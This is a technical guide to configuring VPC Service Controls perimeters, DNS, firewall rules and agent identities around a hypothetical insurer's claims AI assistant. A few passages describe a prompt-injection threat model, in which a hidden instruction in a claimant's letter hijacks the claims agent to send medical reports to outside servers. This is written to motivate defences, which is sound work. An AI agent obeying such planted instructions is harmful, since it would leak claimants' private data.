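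According to Google Cloud, `ANY_IDENTITY` admits even requests with no authentication. If an administrator has made a bucket public by mistake, an ingress rule with `ANY_IDENTITY` for Cloud Storage lets people read the bucket anonymously from any source that the rule accepts. Listing the allowed identities prevents this. If the list would be unmanageable, `ANY_USER_ACCOUNT` and `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` at least exclude anonymous requests.

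Neither of those two types checks which organisation an account belongs to. `ANY_SERVICE_ACCOUNT` admits an outsider's service account, and `ANY_USER_ACCOUNT` admits an employee's personal account. IAM still has to grant such an account access, but one mistaken grant is enough to let it in. A service account's address normally includes its project's name, so the symptom is a successful call in the access logs from an account in a project that the insurer doesn't recognise. The fix is again to name the accounts, or a group that the insurer controls.

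A few operations require a rule that uses `ANY_IDENTITY`. For example, Google Cloud notes that a rule can't name a workload identity, which represents a program running outside Google Cloud, to give it access to the web interface of Managed Airflow, a service that schedules data jobs. Rules that use `ANY_IDENTITY` should limit the source, service and project as narrowly as possible to compensate.

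An asterisk means something different in each field:

| Field | What an asterisk admits |
|---|---|
| `resources` in an ingress rule | Every project in the perimeter, including any that join later |
| `resources` in an egress rule | Every project in Google Cloud, including a stranger's |
| `accessLevel` | Requests from any network |
| `method` | Every method of the service |
| `serviceName` | Every service |

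An asterisk is riskiest in an egress rule's `resources` field, and someone used to writing ingress rules may well type one there out of habit. The mistake shows up when a test copy to an unlisted project succeeds, and replacing the asterisk with project numbers fixes it. Using a Google group in the rule happens to prevent the mistake, because Google Cloud doesn't allow an egress rule to combine identity groups with an asterisk for resources.

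The easiest mistake to miss is in the egress `sources` field. The insurer might decide that the import account should be able to reach the partner only when it works from `claims-ai`, and add the project as a source. Google Cloud ignores the sources in an egress rule unless the rule also turns on a separate setting. Without it, the rule looks restricted on the page but accepts requests from every project in the perimeter. The repair is one line:

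```yaml
  egressFrom:
    identities:
    - serviceAccount:import-job@claims-ai.iam.gserviceaccount.com
    sources:
    - resource: projects/2222
    sourceRestriction: SOURCE_RESTRICTION_ENABLED
```

When an egress rule lists both a project and an access level as sources, a request only has to match one of them. Adding an access level to a rule that already names a project therefore makes the rule looser.

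In August, Google Cloud's *VPC Service Controls release notes* (2026) announced a preview of a recommender that automatically finds some perimeter mistakes, such as sensitive BigQuery and Cloud Storage resources outside any perimeter. The announcement doesn't list loose ingress and egress rules among these mistakes, so a person still needs to review them.

### Mistakes that block a legitimate call

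Rules that are too strict at least produce complaints. The difficulty is that the error often points somewhere other than the cause.

One request can need several permissions, and they must all be in the same operation. Google Cloud's example is a BigQuery request that needs `bigquery.jobs.create` and `bigquery.tables.create`. If an administrator adds permissions one at a time in the web console, it puts them in separate operations. The perimeter then denies the request, even though the rule appears to list every permission the request needs. The administrator can fix this by deleting the entries and adding all the permissions at once. In YAML, the permissions belong under a single `serviceName`, as in the analysts' rule.

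Some services don't support rules for individual methods. Google Cloud names BigQuery sharing, which publishes datasets to other teams and organisations, as one of them. A rule that allows only some of its methods won't work. The fix is to allow all methods and compensate by narrowing the identities, sources and projects that the rule covers.

A denial may appear in the log with the reason `NO_MATCHING_ACCESS_LEVEL` when the access level's address range excludes the caller. Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide shows that the same reason also appears when an ingress rule is missing the caller's identity. The identity is worth checking first because that takes less time.

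Sometimes the address range is the cause. Suppose the deployment machines in `build` reach the internet through Cloud NAT, which gives machines without public addresses a shared one. If an administrator put that shared address in an access level, it would never match. According to Google Cloud, requests from these machines to Google's APIs stay on Google's internal network, so they don't arrive from the Cloud NAT address. The logs show the caller's address as `gce-internal-ip`. An ingress rule that names the project or service account, as the deployment rule does, fixes the problem.

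Rules can also stop working when something they refer to is deleted. If someone permanently deletes a project that an ingress rule lists as a source, Google Cloud may remove the entry from the rule without reporting an error. Entries for deleted accounts, however, stay in the rule. After the insurer deletes a former employee's account, an unrelated edit to the perimeter can fail with a message that an email address is invalid or doesn't exist. A Google Cloud API setting, in preview since September 2026, lets an administrator retrieve and update such a perimeter. Naming groups in rules instead of individual employees avoids most of this work.

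### Access levels for private addresses

The analysts' access level uses the office's public addresses. Machines on a VPC network use private addresses, which many organisations reuse, so a private address identifies a machine only when combined with the name of its network. Until 2024, VPC Service Controls couldn't use private addresses in its rules. Balasubramanian and D'Souza (2024) explain in *Announcing VPC Service Controls with private IPs to extend data exfiltration protection* that the service treated a customer's entire on-premises environment as one network. A company that wanted to admit a single server in its own data centre had to admit the whole data centre. MSCI, the financial data company where D'Souza works, wanted finer control for this reason.

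An access level can now combine a network with a range of addresses on it. The insurer could use one to tighten the deployment rule, which at present accepts requests from every machine on the `build` network that can use the deployment account:

```yaml
- vpcNetworkSources:
  - vpcSubnetwork:
      network: //compute.googleapis.com/projects/build/global/networks/build-net
      vpcIpSubnetworks:
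      - 10.20.0.0/28
```

If only the deployment machines use this small subnet, the rule can name the access level as its source instead of `projects/3333`. A stolen deployment credential would then be useless on the neighboring test machines.

Google Cloud's *Allow access to protected resources from an internal IP address* describes an example with two perimeters. One contains a network with two virtual machines, VM1 and VM2, and the other contains a storage bucket that only VM1 should reach. The bucket's perimeter has an ingress rule that requires requests to come from VM1's subnet, and the network's perimeter has an egress rule with the same requirement and `sourceRestriction` turned on. Without that setting, VM2 could get past the egress rule, but the ingress rule would still stop it. The insurer's import rule has no such backup unless the partner also has a perimeter. Both of Google's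 rules accept any identity and any Cloud Storage method, so they admit whatever is running on VM1's subnet.

A virtual machine with IP forwarding turned on can send requests with a private address other than its own, so a machine elsewhere on the network could appear to be on the approved subnet. Google Cloud recommends turning IP forwarding off. Where some machines need it, the organisation policy `constraints/compute.vmCanIpForward` can limit it to those machines, and firewall rules can limit which addresses they exchange traffic with. If the perimeter rule names the service account as well as the subnet, a false address alone isn't enough to gain access.

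Several other documented limits matter to an administrator working out why a rule doesn't match. Private addresses work only in "basic" access levels, which are lists of conditions, and not in "custom" ones, which use a small expression language. Administrators also can't use private addresses to identify requests from services that Google runs for the customer, such as the database service Cloud SQL. The access levels in an access policy can refer to at most 500 VPC networks in total. If a team deletes a network and creates another with the same name, the rule doesn't match the new network, so the team has to give it a different name. The log of denied requests also replaces the network's name with `__UNKNOWN__`, which makes all of these problems slower to diagnose.

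An administrator can also attach an access level directly to the perimeter, without an ingress rule. This is quick to set up, but the access level then has no "to" block, so it can't limit callers to one method or project. The analysts' access level therefore belongs in their ingress rule.

### A separate identity for each agent

An agent needs an identity to call a managed service. Google Cloud's advice on coding agents describes agents that run under their own identity and agents that act with a user's delegated authority. If the data scientist's agent works under her account, an ingress rule that admits her also admits the agent, and removing the agent's access also removes hers.

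Service accounts avoid that, but teams often run several agents under one account, and a rule that names the account then covers them all. Google Cloud now offers agent identities, which belong to individual agents. Google Cloud says it introduced support for them in rules as a preview on 16 March 2026 and made it generally available on 29 June.

Suppose the insurer adds a second agent to `claims-ai` that checks storm claims against weather records, which a meteorological company keeps in a bucket in project 8888. The existing claims agent reads medical reports and has no reason to contact anyone outside. If both agents shared a service account, the egress rule for the weather records would open the same route for the agent with the medical reports. With separate identities, the rule can name the weather agent alone:

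```yaml
- title: Weather agent reads storm records
  egressFrom:
    identities:
    - principal://TRUST_DOMAIN/WEATHER_AGENT_ID
  egressTo:
    operations:
    - serviceName: storage.googleapis.com
      methodSelectors:
      - method: google.storage.objects.get
    resources:
    - projects/8888
```

If a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter hijacked the claims agent, the perimeter would deny the agent's calls to the outside bucket. The weather agent would still have read-only access to that bucket. The separation helps only if IAM also prevents the weather agent from accessing the medical reports and the claims agent from running anything as the weather agent.

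A rule that names a single agent can still be broad in other ways. Google Cloud's *Control MCP use in a VPC Service Controls perimeter* gives a sample egress rule that applies to one agent but allows every Cloud Storage method on the outside project, so the agent could write data there as well as read it.

A rule can also cover many agents at once. Google Cloud uses the prefix `principal://` for one agent and `principalSet://` for a group of them:

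```
principalSet://TRUST_DOMAIN/attribute.ATTRIBUTE_NAME/ATTRIBUTE_VALUE
principalSet://TRUST_DOMAIN/*
```

The form with an attribute covers agents that share a particular value, and the form with an asterisk covers every agent in the trust domain, the namespace that issued their identities. In Google's sample rule, the trust domain contains the organisation's number, so the asterisk form would probably admit all of the organisation's agents, including ones that other teams create later.

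Many agents call tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting models to tools and data. A custom access level can check whether a request came through MCP, whether the tool only reads, and which client program sent the request. The insurer could use these checks to let agents outside the perimeter look up claims but not change them. They work only for Google Cloud's own MCP servers. The documentation calls the read-only attribute `mcp.tool.is_read_only`, but Bhangale's announcement calls it `mcp.tool.isReadOnly`, so an administrator should test the expression in a dry run before relying on it.

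Bhangale also points out that an administrator can revoke a compromised agent's access at the perimeter immediately. If the agents have separate identities, the insurer could delete the weather agent's rule and leave the claims agent running, whereas revoking a shared service account's access would interrupt every agent that used it.

A request needs only one matching rule to be allowed. Deleting the agent's own rule therefore doesn't cut off its access if another rule admits `ANY_IDENTITY`, or a set of agents that includes this one, to the same place. Deleting the rule also doesn't affect what the agent can do inside the perimeter, so the insurer should remove the agent's IAM permissions at the same time.

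## Blocking services the perimeter cannot protect

VPC Service Controls can't check unsupported services. If the insurer tries to add one to its list of restricted services, Google Cloud returns an error. A virtual machine in `claims-ai` may still be able to send data to that service, and the perimeter will neither deny nor log the call.

For an AI team, the most likely example is the Gemini API for developers, `generativelanguage.googleapis.com`. It offers simpler access to Gemini models than Agent Platform, and programs usually identify themselves to it with an API key that belongs to a project. A hijacked job in `claims-ai` that can't copy medical reports to a stranger's bucket could still send them to this API with a stranger's key, because the perimeter wouldn't check whether the job and the key have the same owner.

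### Where the check is missing

Perimeters do not support some services at all, such as App Engine, which runs web applications. Google Cloud tells customers to keep App Engine projects out of perimeters. *VPC Service Controls step by step guide*, from the cloud consultancy Xebia, describes an organisation policy that prevents teams from enabling chosen services. The policy restricts the insurer's own projects but has no effect on an outsider's project where the service is already enabled.

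Other gaps are individual methods in a service that the perimeter otherwise checks. Perimeters support only the Advanced edition of Cloud Translation, not the Basic edition, so a team that translates claimants' letters has to know which one its code calls. OS Login manages the keys for logging in to virtual machines, and the perimeter doesn't restrict its methods for reading and writing those keys.

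The Video Intelligence API, which the insurer might use on dashcam footage, has a more serious gap because it writes its results to whatever bucket the request names, even one outside the perimeter. When that happens, a results file appears in an unfamiliar project with no matching violation in the log. Google Cloud advises keeping the output bucket in the same perimeter as the input, but the customer has to enforce that in its own code and reviews.

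Pub/Sub subscriptions created before the perimeter are also exempt from it and keep delivering messages, including to addresses outside. The insurer should list its old subscriptions before it enforces the perimeter, delete any it can't explain, and recreate the rest.

The perimeter protects the API that administers a database or file share, but not the network connections that programs usually use to reach the data. For example, it checks a request to export a Cloud SQL database to a bucket, but not a program that connects to the database with a password and reads the same tables. AlloyDB databases, Filestore and NetApp Volumes file shares, and Memorystore in-memory stores have the same limitation.

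The remedy is to treat these connections as ordinary network traffic. An organisation policy can keep Cloud SQL and AlloyDB databases off public IP addresses, and firewall rules can limit which subnets reach them. Permissions on the database's own accounts then determine who can read which table.

Finally, a deployed application has its own web address, separate from the API that deployed it. Knoll notes that a perimeter covers Google's APIs but not application addresses such as those ending in `run.app` or `cloudfunctions.net`. Google Cloud's *Private access options for services* includes these addresses among the services that run on Google's production infrastructure, so a network path that allows traffic to Google in general may also allow traffic to a stranger's application.

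The insurer's own applications can leak as well:

| Application | What the perimeter misses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A service on Cloud Run | It can't use the caller's IAM identity to decide who may call the application | Accept only internal traffic, and have the application check its callers |
| A site on Firebase App Hosting | The site is always on the public internet | Keep claims data off it |
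| An Agent Search widget with public access | A Google-managed account makes the calls, which can bypass the ingress rules | Require users to sign in |

The widget matters most to the insurer because it searches the claims documents. An administrator can spot the problem when the widget answers questions from a network that no rule allows.

### Sending API names to the restricted range

The fix for calls from the insurer's own network starts with the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name such as `storage.googleapis.com` into a numerical address. Unless someone changes the DNS records, machines use Google's default addresses. According to Google Cloud's *Configure Private Google Access*, these addresses serve Gmail, Google Docs and most Google APIs, whether or not perimeters support those APIs.

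Google offers two special ranges instead, which its documentation calls virtual IPs, or VIPs:

| | Restricted range | Private range |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `restricted.googleapis.com` | `private.googleapis.com` |
| IPv4 addresses | 199.36.153.4/30 | 199.36.153.8/30 |
| Services supported by perimeters | Reachable | Reachable |
| Unsupported services | Blocked | Reachable by default |

The `/30` is a block of four addresses, so the restricted range ends at 199.36.153.7 and the private range starts at the next address. An administrator who mistypes one digit, or rounds the range up to a larger block, makes unsupported services reachable again. Google Cloud's *Private Google Access with VPC Service Controls* recommends the restricted range to anyone who doesn't need unsupported APIs.

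To use it, the insurer creates a private DNS zone, a set of records that only its own network sees:

```
gcloud dns managed-zones create google-apis \
  --description="Google APIs on the restricted range" \
  --dns-name=googleapis.com. \
  --visibility=private \
  --networks=claims-net

gcloud dns record-sets create restricted.googleapis.com. \
  --zone=google-apis --type=A --ttl=300 \
  --rrdatas=199.36.153.4,199.36.153.5,199.36.153.6,199.36.153.7

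gcloud dns record-sets create "*.googleapis.com." \
  --zone=google-apis --type=CNAME --ttl=300 \
  --rrdatas=restricted.googleapis.com.
```

The last record directs every name ending in `googleapis.com` to the restricted range. Calls to the developer Gemini API now fail there, while calls to Cloud Storage and Agent Platform still work. Machines without public addresses also need Private Google Access, a subnet setting that lets them reach Google's APIs.

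Names with other endings need their own zones. Artifact Registry, which stores container images, uses `pkg.dev`, and the older Container Registry uses `gcr.io`. If the insurer's machines call Cloud Run applications, the insurer should direct `run.app` to the restricted range too, because Google Cloud guarantees its egress checks for Cloud Run only on that range.

The wildcard record can also break a supported service. Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses for harmful or sensitive content, uses regional addresses that Private Google Access doesn't support. It needs a Private Service Connect endpoint, which gives the service an address inside the customer's network, and a DNS record that points to that endpoint.

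Private Service Connect can also replace the restricted range for Google's APIs in general. The customer then chooses between the `vpc-sc` bundle, which blocks unsupported services, and the `all-apis` bundle, which lets them through.

### Closing the other paths with firewall rules and routes

DNS tells a program where to find a service but doesn't stop the program from connecting somewhere else. Code with a fixed address, or with its own DNS resolver, can still reach Google's default addresses or the private range. A new VPC network allows all outgoing traffic, so the insurer has to deny it explicitly:

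```
gcloud compute firewall-rules create allow-restricted-range \
  --network=claims-net --direction=EGRESS --action=ALLOW \
  --rules=tcp:443 --destination-ranges=199.36.153.4/30 \
  --priority=900

gcloud compute firewall-rules create deny-other-egress \
  --network=claims-net --direction=EGRESS --action=DENY \
  --rules=all --destination-ranges=0.0.0.0/0 \
  --priority=1000
```

Google Cloud applies the rule with the lower priority number first, so the exception overrides the general denial. Encrypted calls need only one port because, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Private Google Access for on-premises hosts*, both special ranges carry only web protocols.

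The second rule also cuts off the insurer's databases, file shares and other internal machines. Each connection that the assistant needs should get its own allow rule, with a specific address and port. These allow rules also control access to data, since a machine with no rule for the payments database can't connect to it, even with a valid password. The second rule also blocks third-party servers on the internet, so agents and package installs that need those servers will require a controlled path to them.

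Denying only the private range wouldn't cover the default addresses, and published ranges change. Google Cloud listed the private range's IPv6 block as a `/64` in December 2025 and as a `/56`, which is 256 times larger, by July 2026. A rule that denies everything except the restricted range doesn't depend on tracking such changes.

Routes provide a second barrier. A route tells the network where to send traffic for a set of addresses, and the default route covers every address without a more specific one. If the insurer deletes the default route, it needs a specific route to the restricted range. Google Cloud's *Set up private connectivity to Google APIs and services* gives the command:

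```
gcloud compute routes create restricted-apis \
  --network=claims-net \
  --destination-range=199.36.153.4/30 \
  --next-hop-gateway=default-internet-gateway
```

Despite the gateway's name, this traffic stays on Google's network. With both controls in place, a mistaken firewall exception doesn't open a path to the internet, because the network has no route to it. Some APIs also offer direct connections through 34.126.0.0/18. The insurer should add a route and a firewall exception for that range only if one of its programs needs it.

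A network that uses IPv6 needs equivalent DNS records, routes and firewall rules for 2600:2d00:0002:1000::/56. Without them, none of the rules above apply to IPv6 traffic.

### Limiting the accessible services

The insurer's network can now reach only the restricted range, but that range gives access to every service that perimeters support, including services that this perimeter doesn't restrict. Google Cloud's *VPC accessible services* describes a company whose network needs only Cloud Storage. Although the company uses the restricted range, someone who steals a virtual machine's credentials could use that machine to take data from other supported services in the same project, such as the Bigtable database.

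The accessible-services list limits which APIs the perimeter's VPC networks can call. The special value `RESTRICTED-SERVICES` stands for everything on the perimeter's restricted list:

```
gcloud access-context-manager perimeters dry-run update ClaimsPerimeter \
  --enable-vpc-accessible-services \
  --add-vpc-allowed-services=RESTRICTED-SERVICES \
  --policy=POLICY_NUMBER
```

The accessible-services setting adds little when the insurer first restricts every supported service, because the two lists are then almost the same. It becomes useful when Google adds support for another service. The restricted range starts to carry that service before anyone at the insurer has put it on the restricted list, so a machine inside could otherwise use it unchecked. The setting stops the machine from calling the service until an administrator restricts it.

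Google Cloud sets three conditions for the limit to be complete. The perimeter must restrict the same services that it makes accessible, its networks must use the restricted range, and firewalls must block other paths. The following table shows what each step adds for calls from a machine in `claims-ai`, assuming that IAM permits them:

| Call | Default DNS | Restricted range in DNS | Firewall and routes added | Accessible services added |
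|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer Gemini API, by name | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same API, at another Google address | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pub/Sub, if the insurer left it off the restricted list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| OS Login's key methods, with OS Login on the restricted list | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Payments database, at an address the firewall allows | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

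OS Login remains accessible because `RESTRICTED-SERVICES` includes it. Google Cloud recommends using accessible services to turn off access to the OS Login API, which means replacing `RESTRICTED-SERVICES` with a list of named services that omits OS Login. The insurer could omit Video Intelligence in the same way if it doesn't analyse video. It is safe to restrict a service without making it accessible, but dangerous to let machines call a service that the perimeter doesn't check.

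The accessible services list can also interrupt programs that rely on another API in the background. These denials appear in the log with the reason `SERVICE_NOT_ALLOWED_FROM_VPC`. Knowledge Catalog, for example, needs BigQuery on both lists. Vertical Autoscaling, a feature of the data-pipeline service Dataflow, works inside a perimeter only if the administrator turns accessible services off entirely. An insurer that doesn't need Vertical Autoscaling should do without it and keep the accessible services list.

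Google's documentation is inconsistent about one of these dependencies. Its September 2026 troubleshooting guide says that the autoscaler for Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers) can fail because the Autoscaling API isn't integrated with perimeters, but the August list of supported products marks that API as fully supported. Adding `autoscaling.googleapis.com` to the restricted list should therefore solve the problem, and a dry run will show whether it does.

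The accessible-services list works only on networks that belong to the perimeter. Knoll warns that egress controls don't apply to a Shared VPC network whose host project is outside the perimeter, which is another reason to put the host project inside. Google Cloud's perimeter recommender also checks for perimeters with no accessible-services list and for lists that don't match the restricted services.

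### Support for AI services

Support changes quickly enough that an administrator should check it before each new deployment. One command prints the current list:

```
gcloud access-context-manager supported-services list
```

For each service, the output shows the support stage, whether the service is available through the restricted range, and whether it has known limitations. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* documents an API that returns the same fields, so the insurer could run a weekly job that reports any change.

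The table below compares Google's December 2025 and June 2026 lists for the restricted range with its August 2026 list of supported products. "Full" means general availability, and "beta" and "preview" mean the same stage.

| Service | API | December 2025 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Platform | `aiplatform` | Full | Full | Full |
| Agent Search and Gemini Enterprise | `discoveryengine` | Full | Full | Full |
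| Model Armor | `modelarmor` | Beta | Full | Full |
| Agent Registry, a catalogue of agents and tools | `agentregistry` | Not listed | Beta | Full |
| Vector Search 2.0, which finds similar items | `vectorsearch` | Not listed | Beta | Full |
| Dialogflow, for building chatbots | `dialogflow` | Beta | Beta | Full |
| Agent Platform Vision, for video analysis | `visionai` | Beta | Beta | Preview |
| Gemini API for developers | `generativelanguage` | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

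In March 2025, Google Cloud corrected the record on Dialogflow, announcing that it had had full support since January 2021. But Google Cloud still marked it as beta in the June 2026 list. When the pages disagree, the command's output is a better guide than either.

The stage describes the perimeter's support for a service, not the maturity of the service. IAM is one of Google Cloud's basic services, yet perimeter support for it is still in preview. An administrator can put a service with preview support on the restricted list, and the perimeter will check calls to it. However, Google Cloud describes such support as ready for testing and wider use but not fully supported for production. The insurer can use such a service in a trial with invented claims, but it shouldn't rely on the perimeter as the main protection for real medical reports in that service.

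Full support doesn't guarantee complete coverage either, so the field for known limitations is worth reading for fully supported services too. The Natural Language API, which analyses text, has full support, but Google Cloud says that restricting it has no effect because the API keeps no data and doesn't run in a customer's project. Vector Search 2.0 depends on other services, so the insurer must also restrict Agent Platform, which turns text into the numerical form that the search compares, and Cloud Storage, which handles bulk transfers.

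### When a needed service has no support

The insurer should first try to replace an unsupported service with a supported one. A team that built a prototype on the developer Gemini API can move it to Agent Platform, which also offers Gemini models, and a team on the Basic edition of Cloud Translation can move to the Advanced edition. Developers have to change credentials and calls, test the results again and check the new price. This work is usually worthwhile for anything that handles claims, because the data stays under the perimeter's control.

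If no replacement exists and the business can manage without the service, the insurer can wait for perimeter support, although it can't know how long that will take. Agent Registry went from no listing to full support in about eight months. Over the same period, Agent Platform Vision stayed in beta or preview, and the developer Gemini API was never listed. Staff may find an unofficial way to use the service during the wait, but a review date and a named owner make that less likely.

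Providers can also withdraw perimeter support for a service. In April 2026, Google Cloud withdrew it for the investigations feature of Gemini Cloud Assist, an assistant for managing cloud systems, and blocked access to the feature from inside perimeters. Customers now have to call the feature from outside. A preview feature is therefore a poor choice for a process that the business can't interrupt.

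If the insurer needs the service now, it can run the service in a project outside the perimeter with data that isn't sensitive. A public App Engine website that explains how to file a claim fits this option well. If the site also has to show regional waiting times, a job inside the perimeter can calculate the averages so that the site never needs access to the claims. The job writes the averages to a bucket in the outside project, under an egress rule that allows only `google.storage.objects.create`.

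Google Cloud also documents how to let an App Engine application outside the perimeter read and write protected data by adding its service account to an access level. Doing this would give this website access to the claims data, which it doesn't need.

Running a service outside the perimeter means maintaining another project, an export job and a rule. Someone must also decide which data is non-sensitive. Removing names from a medical report may not be enough, because a rare injury and a date can still identify the claimant. Once the data is outside, the perimeter can't control where it goes, so the insurer should export only data it could tolerate being leaked.

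If none of these options works, an organisation can consider Google Cloud's service patterns, available since 6 August 2026. They let an administrator specify which API addresses a perimeter's networks may call through the private range or the `all-apis` bundle. This is much safer than opening the private range without limits, but a pattern matches only the address, and a call to the developer Gemini API identifies the project by its key. A pattern that admitted the insurer's calls would also admit calls made with a stranger's key, so the insurer shouldn't use such a pattern for a machine that can read claims data.

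## AI components that run in the provider's own network

The DNS records, firewall rules and routes on the insurer's network, `claims-net`, control only the machines on that network, and much of the claims assistant runs elsewhere. When the insurer starts a training job, a pipeline (a series of data and training steps), an inference endpoint or an agent on Agent Platform, Google often runs it on machines in a network Google owns. Google Cloud says this provider-managed network contains only the insurer's resources, but the insurer doesn't administer it. If a job there connects to the internet, the traffic can leave directly from Google's network, and the insurer's firewall can't block or log it.

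The perimeter still checks these components' calls to restricted services. Their access to the rest of the internet depends on how they connect to the insurer's network, and sometimes on whether they existed before `claims-ai` joined the perimeter. Bhangale's description of the perimeter around Agent Platform as a secure boundary "without additional configuration overhead" is fair for calls from the internet, but outgoing traffic can need extra work.

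### Peering and interfaces

A component in Google's network may need to reach something in the insurer's network. For example, the claims agent might look up policy wording on an internal server. Google offers two ways to connect the networks.

Private services access uses network peering, which joins two networks so that their machines can reach each other at internal addresses. The insurer reserves a block of addresses, Google assigns them to the training or pipeline machines, and the two networks exchange routes. By default, Google's network receives only the routes to the insurer's subnets. Google Cloud's *About accessing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform services through private services access* explains that to connect a data centre as well, a customer must export its custom routes to Google's network.

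With a Private Service Connect interface, the insurer creates a network attachment, a resource that marks where Google may connect, and gives it a subnet. Google then creates a virtual machine with one network connection in Google's network and another in the insurer's subnet.

| | Private services access | Private Service Connect interface |
|---|---|---|
| Used by | Custom training, pipelines, private inference endpoints, Vector Search queries | Custom training, pipelines, private inference endpoints, agents |
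| Recommended addresses for custom training | 8,192 (a `/19`) | 16 (a `/28`) |
| Recommended addresses for pipelines | 2,048 (a `/21`) | 16 (a `/28`) |
| Reach beyond `claims-net` | Data centres, if the insurer exports the routes, but not other peered networks | Other networks, data centres and clouds that `claims-net` has routes to |

Google recommends the interface wherever a service supports it, mainly because it uses fewer addresses and reaches more networks. That reach is also a risk, because a hijacked agent with an interface could try to connect to any server that `claims-net` has a route to, including servers at head office. An agent that uses only Cloud Storage, BigQuery and a hosted model doesn't need an interface, because it can reach those services from Google's network.

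If the agent does need the policy server, the insurer should give the attachment its own subnet and write a firewall rule for that subnet:

```
gcloud compute firewall-rules create agent-to-policy-server \
  --network=claims-net --direction=INGRESS --action=ALLOW \
  --rules=tcp:443 --source-ranges=10.40.0.0/28 \
  --destination-ranges=10.40.1.5/32
```

The rule lets the agent's subnet reach one server on one port. The sample rules in Google Cloud's *Set up a Private Service Connect interface for Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* are much looser because they specify no source addresses and so accept connections from anywhere. One of them also opens the port for remote logins.

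On Agent Platform, Google Cloud uses the permissions of the platform's own service account to authorise connections to a network attachment, whether the attachment is set to accept them automatically or manually. Choosing "manual" therefore does not let an administrator approve each connection. The important control is who may create jobs and agents that name the attachment.

That service account also needs permission to update the attachment. The usual role, Compute Network Admin, lets it change much else on the network. Google Cloud's *Using Private Service Connect interface with Agent Runtime* lists three permissions that a custom role can grant instead: `compute.networkAttachments.get`, `compute.networkAttachments.update` and `compute.regionOperations.get`. Agent Runtime, formerly Agent Engine, is the part of Agent Platform that hosts agents. The insurer should finalize the attachment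 before deploying an agent on Agent Runtime, because changing the agent's interface later means recreating the agent.

### Internet access with and without a perimeter

The table shows whether a component can reach the public internet by default:

| Component | Project outside any perimeter | Project inside a perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Training job, pipeline or endpoint with peering | Yes | Yes, until an administrator turns on VPC Service Controls for the peering |
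| Training job, pipeline or endpoint with an interface | Yes | No |
| Agent without an interface | Yes | No |
| Agent with an interface | No | No |

The entries for components inside a perimeter apply to components created after the project joined it. Where the answer is "no", the insurer can still provide an approved outbound route through a proxy on its own network.

Google's sources conflict on two of these entries. *Agent Engine PSC Explicit Proxy*, a tutorial, says that a deployment with only an interface keeps its default internet access. The product documentation says that the agent's traffic goes into the customer's network, which has no path to the internet unless the customer builds one. A customer's comment under *Vertex AI Agent Engine Networking Overview*, a post on Google's developer forum, supports the documentation. After the customer added a network attachment, their agent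 could no longer reach an outside monitoring service and returned a "network is unreachable" error. The insurer should test this in `build`, where agents run outside the perimeter.

The other disagreement concerns pipelines with peering. Google Cloud says that a perimeter blocks Agent Platform's access to third-party services on the internet, without limiting this to one type of connection. But it also says on the same page that Google's side of a peering has a default route to the internet and unrestricted access to Google's APIs, and that removing them takes a further step. It is safer to assume that a perimeter alone leaves this access in place, and to take that step.

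### Turning on the control for a peering

One command applies the restricted range to Google's side of the connection, and a second checks the result:

```
gcloud services vpc-peerings enable-vpc-service-controls \
  --network=claims-net --service=servicenetworking.googleapis.com

gcloud services vpc-peerings get-vpc-service-controls \
  --network=claims-net --service=servicenetworking.googleapis.com
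```

Google Cloud's *gcloud services vpc-peerings enable-vpc-service-controls* describes the changes that Google makes in its own network:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Default IPv4 route, `0.0.0.0/0` | Leads to the internet | Removed |
| Route to the restricted range, `199.36.153.4/30` | Part of the default route | Has its own route |
| Names ending in `googleapis.com`, `pkg.dev` and `gcr.io` | Lead to Google's ordinary addresses | Lead to the restricted range |
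| Custom routes exported from `claims-net` | Accepted | Still accepted |

These are the same changes that the insurer made on `claims-net`, but they apply to a network that the insurer can't edit directly. Without them, a training job could send data to the developer Gemini API even though no machine on `claims-net` could.

The last row shows a possible gap. Suppose the insurer exports custom routes so that training jobs can use a server at head office, and head office advertises a default route to `claims-net`. Google's network can import that default route, and the jobs may then reach the internet through head office, so Google warns customers not to use the command as their only barrier to the internet. The symptom is that a job can still open an outside web page after the control is on. To fix it, the insurer can stop advertising the default route or block the jobs' addresses at the head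 office firewall.

Turning the control off restores the default route and deletes the DNS zones. An engineer might turn it off while investigating a failed job and forget to turn it back on. Running the second command on a schedule would catch the mistake.

The control affects every supported Google service on the same peering, so another team's service could lose a connection it relies on. Google Cloud describes avoiding this by putting the AI services behind a separate network, connecting that network to the main one by VPN, and turning on the control only in the separate network. This adds a network and a VPN to maintain, so it is worthwhile only if the other service needs the default route.

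### Components older than the perimeter

Agents and model endpoints aren't the only resources that can go wrong when an existing project joins a perimeter:

| Created before the project joined | What happens afterwards | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on Agent Runtime | Keeps running, with public internet access | Data exposed | Deploy it again and delete the old one |
| Pub/Sub push subscription | Keeps sending messages to its address | Data exposed | Delete it, and recreate it if the address qualifies |
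| Gemini Enterprise data store | Keeps working without the new controls | Data exposed | Delete and recreate it |
| Cloud Data Fusion instance, for data pipelines | Has no perimeter protection | Data exposed | Create a new instance |
| Knowledge Catalog lake or data scan | Has no perimeter protection | Data exposed | Recreate it |
| Public file in Cloud Storage | Cached copies can stay readable until they expire | Data exposed for a time | Remove public access and wait for the caches to expire |
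| Inference endpoint | Rejects new model deployments, and a shared public endpoint also rejects prompts | Service broken | Create a new endpoint |

The older agent is much more dangerous than the broken endpoint because nothing seems wrong. It answers questions as before, and the log of denied requests may contain nothing about it. If someone hijacked the agent, it could send medical reports to an outside server. Deploying a new agent doesn't remove this risk while the old one is still running.

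The broken endpoint can also lead to exposure if someone takes `claims-ai` out of the perimeter to get the assistant working again, because that would remove the protection from everything in the project. Endpoints created inside the perimeter would also reject model deployments once the project left.

For Pub/Sub, the exemption covers push subscriptions, in which Pub/Sub sends each message to a web address. According to Google Cloud, a project in a perimeter can create new push subscriptions only for Cloud Run services at their default `run.app` addresses or for Workflows, a service that runs sequences of tasks. Attempts to use any other address fail with an error stating that the organisation's policy prohibits the request. Recreating the old subscriptions therefore also shows which ones the perimeter would have allowed.

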